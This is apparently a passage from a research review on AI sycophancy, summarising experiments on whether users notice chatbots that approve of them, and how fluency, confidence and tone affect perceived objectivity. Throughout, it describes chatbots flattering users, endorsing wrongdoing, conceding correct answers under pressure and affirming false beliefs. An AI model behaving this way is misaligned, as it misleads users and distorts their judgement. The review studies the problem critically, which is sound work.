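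Except for the Reddit posts, where models had to give a one-word verdict, these rates count only replies that explicitly approved or disapproved. On general requests for advice, that was 885 of 3,027 replies for the median model, or 29%. The rest were neutral or irrelevant, or they implied approval, for example by answering the question without commenting on what the user had done. Neutrality and implied approval are hard to tell apart. In the October 2025 preprint of the paper, Cheng and colleagues had two trained annotators sort replies into disapproval, explicit approval, implied approval and neutrality. They agreed on 49% of replies, and most of their disagreements were about whether a reply was neutral or implied approval. Agreement rose to 84% for explicit approval and disapproval alone.

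The experiments with users, which involved 2,405 people in the United States, tested explicit approval, which should be the easiest kind of agreement to notice. In the first two experiments, 1,605 participants imagined they had written one of four Reddit posts describing behaviour that readers had condemned and GPT-4o had excused. Each person read a single reply, which either approved of the behaviour or said it was wrong. In the third, 800 people recalled a real conflict from their lives and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. The researchers had instructed one version of the chatbot to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the other to treat them as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable".

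The table shows estimates of how many points higher or lower people's answers were after approval than after condemnation. Answers were on a scale from 1 to 7, or from 0 to 7 for trust.

| What participants rated | Imagined conflict (first experiment) | Imagined conflict (second experiment) | Real conflict, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Being in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to apologise or make amends | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
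| Quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Trust in the adviser's ability | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Trust in the adviser's integrity | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
| Likelihood of returning for similar questions | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

Participants also wrote to the other person in the dispute. After a condemning reply from the assistant, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% after an approving one.

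Approval changed people's opinions of themselves more than their opinions of the assistant. In the live chats, it raised the perceived quality of the replies by 0.46 points, or about 9%, which implies that people whose behaviour the chatbot had condemned for eight rounds still rated its replies at about 5 out of 7. Users tolerated the critical chatbot quite well and only modestly preferred the flattering one.

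In the first experiment, some participants also read a warm, chatty version of the reply, while others read a machine-like one with the same content. Style did not significantly affect how right people felt or whether they would make amends, but it did affect their trust in the adviser's integrity. Approval raised that trust by an estimated 0.61 points when the wording was machine-like, but by only 0.04 when it was warm. The preprint's figures suggest that this was mainly because a warm tone made people trust the condemning reply more. Some of users' distrust of an assistant that disagrees may therefore be a response to its cold manner.

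In the second experiment, the researchers told some participants that a person had written the reply and others that an AI had. People trusted the supposedly human reply more and rated it higher, but the label did not significantly change how much the reply influenced them.

### Whether the two assistants seemed equally objective

The evidence that participants found both kinds of assistant equally objective is much thinner than Stanford's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* (2026) makes it sound. Stanford says participants reported that both were objective at the same rate, which suggests that users could not tell when an assistant was being overly agreeable. In the preprint, participants wrote a few sentences about the reply or chat afterward, and GPT-4o labeled each text according to whether it described the AI as objective, unbiased or neutral. The label applied to 7%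 of the texts about the sycophantic assistant and 8% of those about the other one, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.18). Cheng and colleagues call this a limited exploratory analysis because it misses anyone who thought the AI was objective but didn't say so.

More than nine in ten participants in each group did not mention objectivity. The *Science* article reports that participants "frequently" described sycophantic models as objective, fair or honest, but that word overstates a figure of 7%.

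Each participant used only one of the assistants and never had to tell them apart, so even identical ratings would not show that users can't. The objectivity label also covered two different remarks, that the AI gave unbiased guidance and that it had not simply taken the user's side. A user might make the first remark about an assistant that approved of her and the second about one that condemned her, and both would get the same label.

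Neither assistant in the live chats was objective, because the researchers had fixed its verdict in advance. Users who considered the two equally objective would have been right about the comparison, and wrong only if they thought both were highly objective. A count of the users who mentioned objectivity can't show whether they thought that.

In the second experiment, the researchers asked participants directly how objective the adviser was. The reply's verdict had more influence on people who thought the adviser objective. For them, the estimated effect of approval was larger by 0.72 for feeling in the right and by 0.52 for unwillingness to make amends. The main text of the *Science* article does not compare how objective participants thought the adviser was after approving and condemning replies.

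The researchers later cited this as evidence that perceived objectivity makes sycophancy more harmful, in an exchange of letters that Simanaitis (2026) quotes in *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy*. They may be right, but the causation could also run the other way. Participants could judge the adviser only after seeing its reply, and anyone it had convinced would naturally call it objective.

The press release also quotes Dan Jurafsky, the paper's senior author, who thinks users know that models flatter people but don't know that the flattery is making them more self-centred and morally dogmatic. If he is right, users know about sycophancy in general but miss its effect on themselves, as research on the bias blind spot would suggest.

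### Political conversations

Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, ran three experiments with 3,285 people, covering four political topics and four language models. Some chatbots validated the participant's view and others challenged it. People saw the agreeing chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeing ones as highly biased. They also preferred the agreeing chatbots and more often chose to talk to them.

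Naive realism predicts this pattern, which is the best evidence so far that people mistake agreement for impartiality. It doesn't show that participants failed to notice the agreement. They evidently could recognise a slant, since they saw one in the chatbots that disagreed with them, but they didn't apply the same standard to chatbots that slanted the conversation in their favour.

The result also differs from the near-tie in the reflections from Cheng's study. Counting who volunteers a remark is a much weaker measure than asking about bias, and that alone could explain the difference. The subject may matter too. People who discuss a quarrel usually want advice and may accept that an honest adviser will sometimes criticise them, whereas people who discuss politics may see disagreement as the other side's opinion.

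Short conversations with the agreeing chatbots made people's political attitudes more extreme and certain, and conversations with the disagreeing ones made them less so. This adds to the conflicting evidence on whether agreement strengthens political views. Rathje and colleagues also found that conversations with the agreeing chatbots inflated people's belief that they were above average in traits such as intelligence and empathy.

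The researchers then separated two things that a sycophantic chatbot does. Presenting facts on only one side made attitudes more extreme and more certain, while validating the user made the conversation more enjoyable. People warned about sycophancy would probably look for flattery, but a user who discounted every compliment might still accept the one-sided selection of facts that changed people's views.

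### Students who used both kinds of chatbot

Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025), in *Invisible Saboteurs*, had each participant use both a sycophantic chatbot and a more critical one, then asked whether they had noticed a difference. The 24 participants were undergraduates who knew the basics of machine learning. Each repaired two programs, one that predicted people's incomes and one that predicted wine quality, with a different chatbot for each. The researchers had planted four errors in each program. The students worked with each chatbot for 10 to 15 minutes.

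Both chatbots ran on GPT-4.1. Before either one replied, another copy of the model identified any misconceptions in the student's message and passed them on. The researchers told one chatbot to go along with the student's beliefs. They gave the other chatbot no such instruction, so it tended to correct the misconceptions. When a question contained no misconception, the chatbots' answers were about equally accurate.

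Students achieved on average 49% of the possible improvement in their programs' performance with the critical chatbot and 5% with the sycophantic one. The latter figure was not statistically distinguishable from no improvement. The two chatbots did not differ significantly in how helpful, reliable or enjoyable students rated them.

In the interviews, seven of the 24 students described a difference related to sycophancy, such as one chatbot agreeing more or offering fewer alternatives. Five described another difference, such as formatting, tone or the depth of the explanations. Twelve described none. This was a demanding test of noticing because the interviewers never suggested that the chatbots behaved differently. Some students may have seen that a chatbot agreed with them but not thought it worth mentioning.

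Several students who sensed a difference blamed themselves. One thought the sycophantic chatbot had offered no alternatives because the student hadn't asked open-ended questions. Another attributed a poor result to asking uninformed questions. Even one of the seven who noticed the sycophancy said the wording of the prompts might have caused it.

These students were only partly right about why the chatbot agreed with them. It did agree because of what they had written, and a different question would have received a different answer. But they didn't realize that another assistant would have corrected the same mistaken question. The experiment's design made this hard to discover, because each student used the two chatbots on different programs and asked them different things. An outside expert who compared the chatbots' replies to the same mistaken questions judged the sycophantic one more validating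 77% of the time and the other one 3% of the time.

Although half of the students noticed nothing, as a group they rated the critical chatbot higher for helping them consider alternative ideas. They also reported being more engaged when they used it and thought their programs had improved more. So they sensed that they were getting less from the sycophantic chatbot, but most did not connect this with its agreeing with them.

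Knowing about sycophancy seems to have done little to help students notice it. When the interviewers asked about ordinary chatbots, twelve students described ones that had given inconsistent answers in order to keep agreeing. Four of those twelve had noticed the sycophancy in the experiment, compared with three of the other twelve. The numbers are tiny, but they fit Jurafsky's suggestion that people can know about the problem in general and overlook it in their own conversations.

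One student said that someone absorbed in a problem follows the same path and doesn't notice. This supports Campbell and Kirmani's theory that people miss flattery because they are busy, since debugging an unfamiliar program demands more attention than most chats. Another student spent several turns trying to fix irrelevant code because the sycophantic chatbot had confirmed a wrong guess. This student said the chatbot had only done what it was asked, but made that observation in an interview after the session had ended.

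Users could also mark a chatbot down for correctly disagreeing with them. One student was sure that a program was not overfitting (learning its training examples so closely that it does badly on new ones). The critical chatbot explained that it was. The student ignored the advice and later gave the chatbot a low rating for reliability because it had insisted that the program was overfitting.

With only 24 participants, the results are imprecise. Seven out of 24 is 29%, but the true share among similar students could be from about 15% to 49%. The study was large enough to detect medium-sized differences in ratings, but it could easily have missed smaller ones. Sycophancy becomes apparent only gradually, so some of the students who noticed nothing after 15 minutes might have noticed after several weeks. On the other hand, these students knew something about how such models work and most used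 chatbots daily, which may have made them more likely than other people to notice.

### More sycophancy than the default

Cheng's, Rathje's and Bo's groups each compared an agreeing assistant with a less agreeable one. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) also included an assistant with no special instructions. All the assistants in that study ran on the same OpenAI model, GPT-5.4-mini. One was told to put accuracy before agreement while remaining respectful, another to be mildly sycophantic, and a third to be strongly sycophantic.

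The researchers first measured the assistants' behaviour with standard tests. In one, a simulated user repeatedly challenged the assistant's answers to factual questions. In a two-sided test, they counted how often the assistant told both people in a personal conflict that they were not at fault. They then asked 200 people to discuss three debatable proposals with one of the assistants. The proposals were stronger content moderation on social media, a four-day working week and a ban on single-use plastics. Afterwards, participants rated the assistant on five-point scales.

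| Assistant | Correct after repeated challenges | Cleared both sides of a conflict | Respect, relative to accuracy-first | Satisfaction, relative to accuracy-first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy-first | 81.9% | 19.4% | – | – |
| Default | 59.6% | 24.6% | +0.78 | +0.64 |
| Mildly sycophantic | 44.7% | 40.7% | +0.71 | +0.47 |
| Strongly sycophantic | 8.7% | 62.7% | +0.81 | +0.52 |

Users rated the accuracy-first assistant well below the others for respect and satisfaction, and trusted it 0.52 points less than the default. But making the assistant more sycophantic than the default did not significantly improve any of these ratings. Users were about as satisfied with the strongly sycophantic version as with the default, even though it gave up nearly all its correct answers under pressure. With roughly 50 people per assistant, the experiment could have missed differences of about a quarter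 of a point.

One explanation is that the default assistant was already sycophantic. When users stated a view in a multiple-choice test, it gave the matching answer 72% to 80% of the time, where 50% would be neutral. It was even slightly more likely than the sycophantic versions to praise work more warmly after a user said they liked it.

Participants may also have had little chance to see the difference. A strongly sycophantic assistant stands out when someone states a falsehood or argues against a correct answer, which rarely happens in conversations about a four-day week. The conversations were also short, averaging 3.4 exchanges.

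The strongest version's ratings did not fall, although Jones's dilemma suggests they would have if users had recognised its flattery and resented it. This is weak evidence that users failed to notice, because some may have recognised the flattery and liked it. Naveed and Fain asked about respect, satisfaction and trust, which measure approval and do not directly measure detection in any of the four senses.

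The low respect ratings are ambiguous in the same way. The instructions for the accuracy-first assistant affected its tone as well as how often it agreed, so users may have disliked its tone more than its disagreement. Cheng's first experiment gives this possibility some support, because warm wording narrowed the gap in trust between approval and condemnation.

The effects on opinions were small. Participants changed their rating of a proposal in about 37% of discussions, with no significant difference between the assistants. They became less confident in 13.9% of discussions with the accuracy-first assistant, compared with 3.6% of those with the default, though this result was less certain after adjusting for the number of tests run.

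In a second study, 198 people got feedback on two emails, one complaining about the wrong headphones and the other about noisy neighbours. Those who used the accuracy-first assistant added about 15 words to their drafts, compared with 9 for those who used the default. The final emails were of similar quality with either assistant, so users would learn little about an assistant's candour from their results in a task like this. Bo's students had much clearer evidence, since their programs hardly improved with the sycophantic chatbot, but they still rated it about as helpful as the other one.

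### Choosing a neutral comparison

To measure how much sycophancy affects people, researchers need to know how those people would have responded to an assistant that wasn't sycophantic, but none of the obvious assistants to compare against is neutral.

A condemning assistant exaggerates the contrast. The effect of approval in Cheng's live chats, 1.03 points on feeling in the right, is the sum of two parts:

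(approval − neutral) + (neutral − condemnation) = 1.03.

The experiment doesn't show how much of the difference in confidence came from sycophancy and how much from condemnation. If a neutral conversation would have left people halfway between the two groups, sycophancy raised their confidence by about 0.5 points and condemnation lowered it by the same amount. At one extreme, condemnation might have caused the whole difference. Rathje's finding that agreement and disagreement moved political attitudes in opposite directions makes that unlikely, but opinions about a quarrel may not change in the same way as political attitudes.

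Users also did not always deserve condemnation. In the experiments with imagined conflicts, the critical reply matched the judgement of Reddit readers. For the live chats, however, the researchers sought out conflicts in which reasonable arguments could support either person, so an assistant that always found the user at fault would be as unfair as one that never did.

Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments lacked a neutral condition, and explain that users often interpreted neutral replies as implicit approval. Someone who describes a quarrel and hears no criticism may reasonably conclude that the assistant saw nothing to criticise. This makes it difficult to write a reply that users will take as neutral.

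An ordinary assistant is the most realistic comparison, but it isn't neutral either. When the researchers gave GPT-4o and GPT-5 the same conversations to continue, the models endorsed users' actions about as often as the deliberately sycophantic chatbot did. Naveed and Fain's default assistant also agreed with users far more than half the time. Researchers who compared such a default with a sycophantic assistant might find equal ratings and conclude that people can't detect sycophancy, even though both assistants were sycophantic.

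Bo's critical chatbot comes closest to the ideal. It wasn't instructed to be harsh, it corrected students mainly when they were wrong, and it otherwise performed about as well as the sycophantic one. But building it required a list of the errors in each program, and nobody can prepare a similar list for a personal dispute, such as a quarrel between siblings.

In a letter to *Science*, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI* (2026), Shaoshuai Meng objected that the highly rated online comments and expert answers used as the human comparison may not represent how people respond in social life, where they flatter each other too. Cheng's group replied in *Social calibration of sycophantic AI—Response* (2026) that the right human comparison depends on the role users want the AI to play. An editor, an assistant and a neutral outsider should agree at different rates, and users often treat one chatbot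 as all three. The group had used strangers with no stake in the conflict because people often see AI as an outside source of neutral information.

That is a good reason for the choice, but the choice also means the 49% figure shows only that models take the user's side more often than disinterested strangers do. A friend might side with the user as often as a chatbot does, though the user would presumably know that the friend was on their side.

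Researchers could study perceived objectivity without a neutral assistant by showing the same reply to people on opposite sides of a dispute. If the people it favours call it objective and the others call it biased, the difference must come from the readers. Vallone, Ross and Lepper did this with television news, and Klem and Peters's paired accounts would be suitable material for doing it with chatbots.

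### Missing the agreement or calling it fair

The experiments support two explanations for why users don't object to sycophancy. In the debugging study, many students seem not to have noticed it. In personal and political conversations, people more likely noticed the agreement and took it as a sign that the assistant was fair.

The subject of the conversation probably accounts for much of this. A student who asks how to fix a suspected error wants working code, and a sycophantic assistant supplies code for the wrong problem without saying that it has accepted the student's diagnosis. Someone who asks whether she behaved badly is asking for a verdict, so she can hardly miss being told that she didn't. In one reflection that Cheng and colleagues used as an example, a user called the AI's response "both validating and eye opening" and praised its objective perspective. The user had noticed being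 validated and did not think it made the assistant less objective.

An agreeing reply can be fair, because the user may be right. In the imagined conflicts, the Reddit readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong, so people who considered an approving reply fair were probably too generous. In the ambiguous real conflicts, a careful adviser might sometimes have approved too. Even then, the user would be mistaken to treat the chatbot's approval as evidence that she was right, because it had been instructed to approve of whatever she had done.

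A preference for the agreeing assistant and high ratings for trust or objectivity are consistent with both explanations. Researchers could separate the two explanations by asking users whether the assistant had agreed with them.

Users may miss an assistant's agreement more often in everyday use than in the experiments on personal conflicts. Users in those experiments received explicit approval, whereas most of the ordinary replies to general requests for advice in Cheng's survey of 11 models contained no explicit verdict.

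## How fluency, confidence and tone shape judgements of objectivity

A user who can't check an assistant's answer, or see what it would have told someone else, has to judge it by how well it reads, how sure it sounds, how long and friendly it is, and the fact that a computer wrote it. Features of wording that can change without affecting a reply's accuracy are *surface cues*, and any of them might make an agreeing assistant look more impartial than it is. But most of the relevant experiments asked people whether a reply was true or trustworthy, and few asked whether it was objective. These judgements differ because a user can think an adviser is both competent and biased.

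### Fluency

*Processing fluency* is how easy a person finds it to take something in. People often mistake that ease for a sign of truth. *Processing of veracity cues* describes an experiment in which Reber and Schwarz showed participants true and false factual statements, printed in black or yellow on white. Participants judged the hard-to-read yellow statements true about as often as chance would predict. They judged the black ones true more often than that, whether or not they were true.

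Repetition has a similar effect, and psychologists have studied it much more. Dechêne, Stahl and colleagues pooled the research in *The truth about the truth* (2010) and reported that trivia statements seem truer to people who have come across them before. Knowing the subject gives little protection, as Fazio and colleagues (2015) found that the effect was about as large when participants knew enough to judge a statement as when they didn't.

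A sycophantic assistant repeats the user's own claim. For example, a user who thinks her brother was selfish types this and then reads it again in tidier prose. A reply that disagreed would raise considerations she hadn't thought of, which take more effort to follow. Agreement may therefore feel truer partly because it is familiar, and not only because it is welcome. This is an extrapolation from experiments on trivia, which measured perceived truth rather than perceived objectivity.

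The effect of polished writing is harder to predict, because nearly everything an assistant writes is polished. *Fluency, prediction and motivation* distinguishes absolute fluency, how easy something is to process, from relative fluency, how easy it is compared with other things. The comparison seems to matter a good deal, since in 2009 Dechêne's group found a larger repetition effect when people judged a mixture of old and new statements than when every statement was old. If the same holds for polish, it won't make one of an assistant's answers seem truer than another, but it could still make them seem truer than a friend's half-finished text messages.

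When a person writes clearly, that is probably some evidence of knowledge, since it is hard to explain clearly what one doesn't understand. But a language model can write a wrong answer as fluently as a right one.

### Confidence and length

People also believe speakers who sound sure, a habit psychologists call the *confidence heuristic*. It works fairly well among acquaintances, because people who sound sure are often better informed and those who are confidently wrong lose credibility. With a language model, it works only if the model sounds more confident when it is more likely to be right.

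Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, tested how well people can judge from a model's wording how likely its answer is to be right. Researchers can extract a probability that the model assigns to its answer, but users don't normally see it. Participants read only the question and the model's explanation, then estimated the chance that the answer was right. Across the main experiments, 301 people each judged 40 answers.

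The table compares the models' hidden probabilities with people's estimates. Each figure is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer received a higher rating than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Model | The model's own probabilities | People reading its ordinary explanations |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM2 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o | 0.78 | 0.59 |

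So the models had useful information about their own reliability, but hardly any of it reached the reader. People also overestimated the models' accuracy on the multiple-choice questions. They chose the model's option 82% of the time. When they chose a different option, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions.

In a second experiment, the researchers had the models write explanations that began with some version of "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". Each step up in expressed confidence raised people's estimates. The explanations also came in three lengths. The shortest gave only the answer and the statement of confidence, in about nine words, and the longest typically had 64 to 115 words. Longer explanations made people more confident without making them better at telling right answers from wrong ones. On the same scale as the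 table, they scored 0.54 with the long explanations and 0.57 with no explanation.

Length can give some indication of whether a reply is accurate. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, found that each extra 100 characters in a reply was associated with an error rate 0.32 percentage points lower. At that rate, a reply about 300 characters longer would be one percentage point less likely to be wrong.

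Expressed confidence can become a good guide to accuracy if developers make it match the model's internal confidence. Steyvers and colleagues simulated this by keeping only the judgements where the explanation sounded unsure and the model's confidence was low, or the explanation sounded sure and the model's confidence was high. People's estimates then matched the models' accuracy much better, although their own answers did not improve.

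These findings concern perceived accuracy, and confidence could have the opposite effect on perceived objectivity. An adviser who has heard one side of a family quarrel and says the user's brother is certainly selfish sounds partisan. If the adviser instead writes that it's hard to be sure, but that the user's hurt seems reasonable, the reply sounds fair even though it still takes her side. Hedging might therefore make sycophantic agreement seem balanced. The participants in these experiments had no side to take, so their ratings can't show whether this happens.

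Users could in principle learn from experience which cues to ignore, but *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) shows that they need to find out whether the assistant was right. Participants answered 30 difficult two-option questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic, then discussed five of them with an assistant that argued for an assigned answer. When participants saw the correct answer after each conversation, they went along with a consistently right assistant 67% of the time and a consistently wrong one 21% of the time. Without the correct answers, the figures were 38% and 48%, so the wrong assistant was at least as persuasive as the right one. Someone who asks an assistant about a quarrel with her brother also has no correct answer to check its response against.

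### Agreement with and without praise

*Register* is the style of language that suits a social situation, such as clinical, formal or chatty. *When AI Takes Sides on Questions of Faith* (2026), a paper on chatbots' answers to people thinking of changing religion, suggests that a dry register can make users more open to undue influence. It points out that language models are persuasive partly because they use facts and numbers, which readers perceive as objective.

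Sun and Wang (2026), in *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, tested how a chatbot's tone affects the way people respond to its agreement. They had 224 Americans talk about self-driving cars with a chatbot built on GPT-4o, for about six minutes on average. They chose the topic because opinion was fairly evenly divided, with 45% of people in a pilot survey in favour and 40% against. Every chatbot opened with a neutral overview and asked for the participant's view. Then half of the chatbots gave only arguments on the participant's side, while the other half continued to give arguments on both sides. Within each half, some chatbots were warm and full of praise ("That's an excellent point!"), while others used professional language without praise or emotion.

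Afterwards, participants rated how much they agreed that the chatbot's replies felt artificial, that the replies seemed insincere, and that the chatbot was pretending in order to please its users. The last item comes close to measuring attribution. Sun and Wang reversed the scores to get a rating of *perceived authenticity* from 1 to 7.

| Register | Gave both sides | Took the user's side |
|---|---|---|
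| Praising | 4.03 | 3.55 |
| Neutral | 3.71 | 4.09 |

Taking the user's side made the praising chatbot seem 0.48 points less authentic and the neutral one 0.38 points more so. The contrast between those two effects is

(4.09 − 3.71) − (3.55 − 4.03) = 0.86,

which is statistically significant, though not by much (p = 0.033). The two effects are shakier taken singly. With a standard error of about 0.2 on each average, neither is clearly distinguishable from chance. The experiment gives moderate evidence that register changes how people receive agreement, and weaker evidence that neutral agreement beats neutral balance.

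Sun and Wang report that neutral agreement increased trust and effusive agreement reduced it, but they inferred this from a statistical model in which authenticity leads to trust. Participants rated both at the end of the conversation, so the direction is an assumption. Praise also made the chatbot feel more like a social presence, and agreement left people less irritated and less inclined to look for flaws. These effects were associated with more trust, so an effusive, agreeing chatbot could lose some trust by seeming less authentic but gain some through these other effects.

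To check that the chatbots behaved as intended, Sun and Wang also asked participants whether the chatbot had seemed to adjust its opinions to match theirs. The average rating was 4.58 out of 7 among participants whose chatbot did this and 4.01 among those whose chatbot kept giving both sides. Participants barely noticed the difference, even though the researchers had made it as stark as they could. Sun and Wang don't break these ratings down by the chatbot's tone, so we can't tell whether praise helped people notice.

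Participants' comments show how someone can notice a chatbot's agreement and explain it away. One 26-year-old who talked to the neutral, agreeing chatbot said it seemed to agree with him, but he didn't think it was programmed to, because he felt he had been making good points. In the terms used earlier, he noticed the agreement but failed to attribute it correctly. Of those whose chatbot praised and agreed with them, 26 expressed scepticism, and one compared it to a "yes man". But a 69-year-old in the same group found it warm and thought it had "pleasantly countered" his statements.

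The design has two weaknesses. Participants rated the praising chatbots as only slightly more complimentary than the neutral ones (4.97 against 4.81), which makes it odd that register mattered as much as it did. The neutral chatbots were also more formal, so formality may explain part of the effect that Sun and Wang attribute to the absence of praise.

Cheng's first experiment offers some support, since approval raised trust in the adviser's integrity mainly when the wording was machine-like. Jones and colleagues found that flattery was the tactic most associated with successful persuasion, but their assistants were arguing for an assigned answer, whatever the participant thought. Praise from an adviser with its own position may seem sincere, as it did in Sun and Wang's experiment. It is also possible that the assistants praised participants who were already changing their minds.

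### Models trained to be warm

People have some reason to be suspicious of a gushing assistant. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher used GPT-4o to make 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations warmer while keeping their content, then trained five language models on the rewritten replies. On questions about general knowledge, medicine and conspiracy theories, the warmer models gave wrong answers 7.4 percentage points more often than the original models.

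The gap in errors grew to 11 points when the user also stated a false belief, such as that the capital of France is London. Ibrahim and colleagues report that the warm models were about 40% more likely than the originals to affirm such beliefs. Together, these figures imply rates of roughly 28% for the original models and 39% for the warm ones. When the user expressed sadness, the gap reached 11.9 points, even without including the effect of a stated belief.

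When the researchers trained three of the models on cold, concise versions of the same replies, the models' accuracy stayed about the same or improved, so training itself didn't cause the drop in accuracy. Instructing a model to be warm, without retraining it, had a weaker and less consistent effect.

Warmth is therefore a modest sign of sycophancy in these models. The original models still went along with many false beliefs (28%), so a plain tone is poor evidence that an assistant is independent. The experiments tested the models' behaviour, not users' perceptions, and nobody has shown that users who distrust warmth are responding to this difference in accuracy. The link between warmth and sycophancy could also disappear if a developer trained a model on examples of warm disagreement.

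### Expecting a computer to be impartial

Users may think of a computer as neutral before they read any of its answers, and *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) reviews evidence for this. In work by Vicente and colleagues, participants considering medical decisions saw AI systems as objective and impartial even when the systems reproduced biases in their training data. Li found that people think algorithms are less prone than humans to self-interest or bad intentions. The review adds that chatbots encourage this impression by using an encyclopedic tone, referring to "studies", and often presenting answers as summaries of existing views.

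The belief that an assistant is impartial is partly correct, since the assistant has nothing to gain from, for example, a quarrel between a woman and her brother. But someone who looks only for self-interest will miss a bias that comes from training.

It is doubtful whether believing that an AI is objective makes its agreement more convincing. In the cleanest test, the second experiment by Cheng and colleagues, labelling a reply as human or AI made no significant difference to how far approval swayed people. When the reply was labelled human, though, people rated the adviser's integrity 1.09 points higher and the quality of the reply 0.64 points higher. The researchers also asked how objective the adviser was, but the main text doesn't make the comparison between labels that would have tested the belief directly.

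Labelling a message as AI-generated can make it less persuasive. *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction* (2025) describes a study in which people found pro-vaccination messages written by language models more persuasive than those written by people, unless the messages were clearly labelled as AI-generated.

Jones and colleagues seem to have found the reverse. In their last experiment, participants relied on AI advisers 83% of the time and on human advisers 65%. In that experiment, though, the humans wrote their own arguments, and one of them argued for the right answer with mistaken reasoning, so the AI's advantage may have come from better arguments. The subject may matter too, since people could easily trust a machine more on a physics puzzle and a person more on a quarrel.

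Chatbots influence people less when people no longer presume they are neutral. When DiGiuseppe and Robison warned people that ChatGPT was biased against their party, those who read the stronger warning rated it 0.31 standard deviations less persuasive, and their general trust in chatbots fell by 0.10. However, that chatbot was arguing against what participants believed. Telling people that a chatbot is hostile to their side gives them a reason to resist it, but a bias in their favour may worry them less.

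### The verdict or the wording

Perhaps fluency, confidence and tone matter little, and people call an assistant objective because it agrees with them. The best evidence for this is Rathje's finding that people saw bias in chatbots that disagreed with them but not in those that agreed. Both kinds of chatbot were fluent, and everyone knew they were talking to an AI, so fluency and the machine label are poor explanations for the difference in judgement.

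Features that all assistants share could still raise trust in all of them equally, which would explain why people consult them about quarrels. Those features would then determine how much weight people give the verdict, while whether it looks fair would depend on the verdict itself.

Cheng's results also suggest that the verdict matters more than the tone. Tone did not change the effect of approval on users' judgements of themselves, and earlier research that the group cites found that people think algorithms are fairer when the outcome suits them. The effects of verdict and tone are closer in size for trust in the adviser's integrity. Approval added 0.61 points when the wording was machine-like, and Cheng and colleagues estimate that warm wording added 0.41 when the reply was condemning, though this second estimate is imprecise, with a plausible range from 0.04 to 0.78.

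Two findings are hard to explain by the assistant's verdict alone. Steyvers's participants had no preferred answer, yet confident and lengthy wording swayed them. Sun and Wang's two agreeing chatbots both took the user's side, but the neutral one seemed 0.54 points more authentic. The verdict probably matters most when users have a stake in the answer, while the wording affects whether they think the agreement is sincere. Users without a stake are probably swayed by the wording because they have little else to go on.

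A proper test would vary both the assistant's verdict and its tone, then ask people how objective it was. Naveed and Fain called their accuracy-first assistant "objective" but never asked users whether it seemed so. Cheng's group varied both verdict and tone in their first experiment but didn't measure perceived objectivity. They measured it in their second, but kept the machine-like wording throughout. *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"* (Hedrih, 2026) describes another promising design, Rathje's third experiment, with 1,183 people, in which some of the agreeing chatbots supplied facts and others only validated the user. Comparing how biased the two kinds of chatbot seemed would show whether a factual style makes agreement look impartial.

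### If the praise goes and the agreement stays

If users do rely on effusive praise to recognise sycophancy, they would have to judge from the agreement itself when an assistant dropped the praise and kept agreeing. In the earlier adviser example, the user was 70% sure of her claim, and one agreement multiplied the odds of sycophancy by about 1.53, raising her suspicion from 30% to 40%.

Now let her believe that sycophants praise her in 60% of their agreeing replies and honest advisers in 20%. These numbers are invented too. Agreement with praise multiplies the odds by

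1.53 × (0.60 ÷ 0.20) ≈ 4.6,

which takes her suspicion from 30% to 66% after a single reply. Agreement without praise multiplies them by

1.53 × (0.40 ÷ 0.80) ≈ 0.77,

and her suspicion *falls*, to about 25%. She has learned to distrust praise, as some users of deployed chatbots have, and so a sycophant that never praises her looks more honest each time it agrees. Sun and Wang's neutral, agreeing chatbot may have benefited from the same reasoning.

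Developers have an incentive to make an assistant sound more sober without making it less agreeable, and may do so unintentionally. In 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that it described as "overly flattering or agreeable". These are separate faults, and users can notice flattery far more easily. A company that responds to complaints will therefore hear mostly about flattery, and can stop the complaints by changing the assistant's tone.

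Toning an assistant down might also reduce its agreement, since the models Ibrahim and colleagues trained on cold replies were no less accurate than the originals and sometimes more so. Developers can't assume this will happen, and they can't use users' ratings of sincerity to check whether it has. They can check with the two-sided test, which compares the assistant's verdicts regardless of tone.

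## Whether outside readers and automatic detectors can tell

People are good at recognizing sycophancy when they read a stranger's chat with a sycophantic assistant. The best evidence comes from the studies Rehani and colleagues ran for their Social Sycophancy Scale. In these studies, 877 people across three samples rated conversations about personal or moral problems. The researchers had instructed some of the chatbots to be highly sycophantic and others to show little sycophancy.

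The ratings fell into three related groups, or facets. *Uncritical agreement* means supporting the user's view without questioning it, *obsequiousness* means excessive deference and flattery, and *excitement* means enthusiasm about what the user says. The table gives results from the second sample, on a scale from 1 to 5. Cohen's d is the gap between the two averages, measured in standard deviations.

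| Facet | Sycophantic chatbot | Less sycophantic chatbot | Cohen's d | Correlation with trust | Correlation with liking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncritical agreement | 4.46 | 2.70 | 2.17 | −0.01 | 0.02 |
| Obsequiousness | 3.82 | 2.17 | 1.85 | −0.26 | −0.20 |
| Excitement | 3.93 | 3.51 | 0.46 | 0.24 | 0.28 |
| Whole scale | 4.09 | 2.70 | 2.32 | −0.08 | −0.02 |

If the scores follow a bell curve, a d of 2.32 means that a random rating of the sycophantic chatbot would be higher than a random rating of the other one about 95% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. In the third sample, which had new readers and new conversations, d was 1.57, or about 87%. People can therefore detect sycophancy in at least some conditions.

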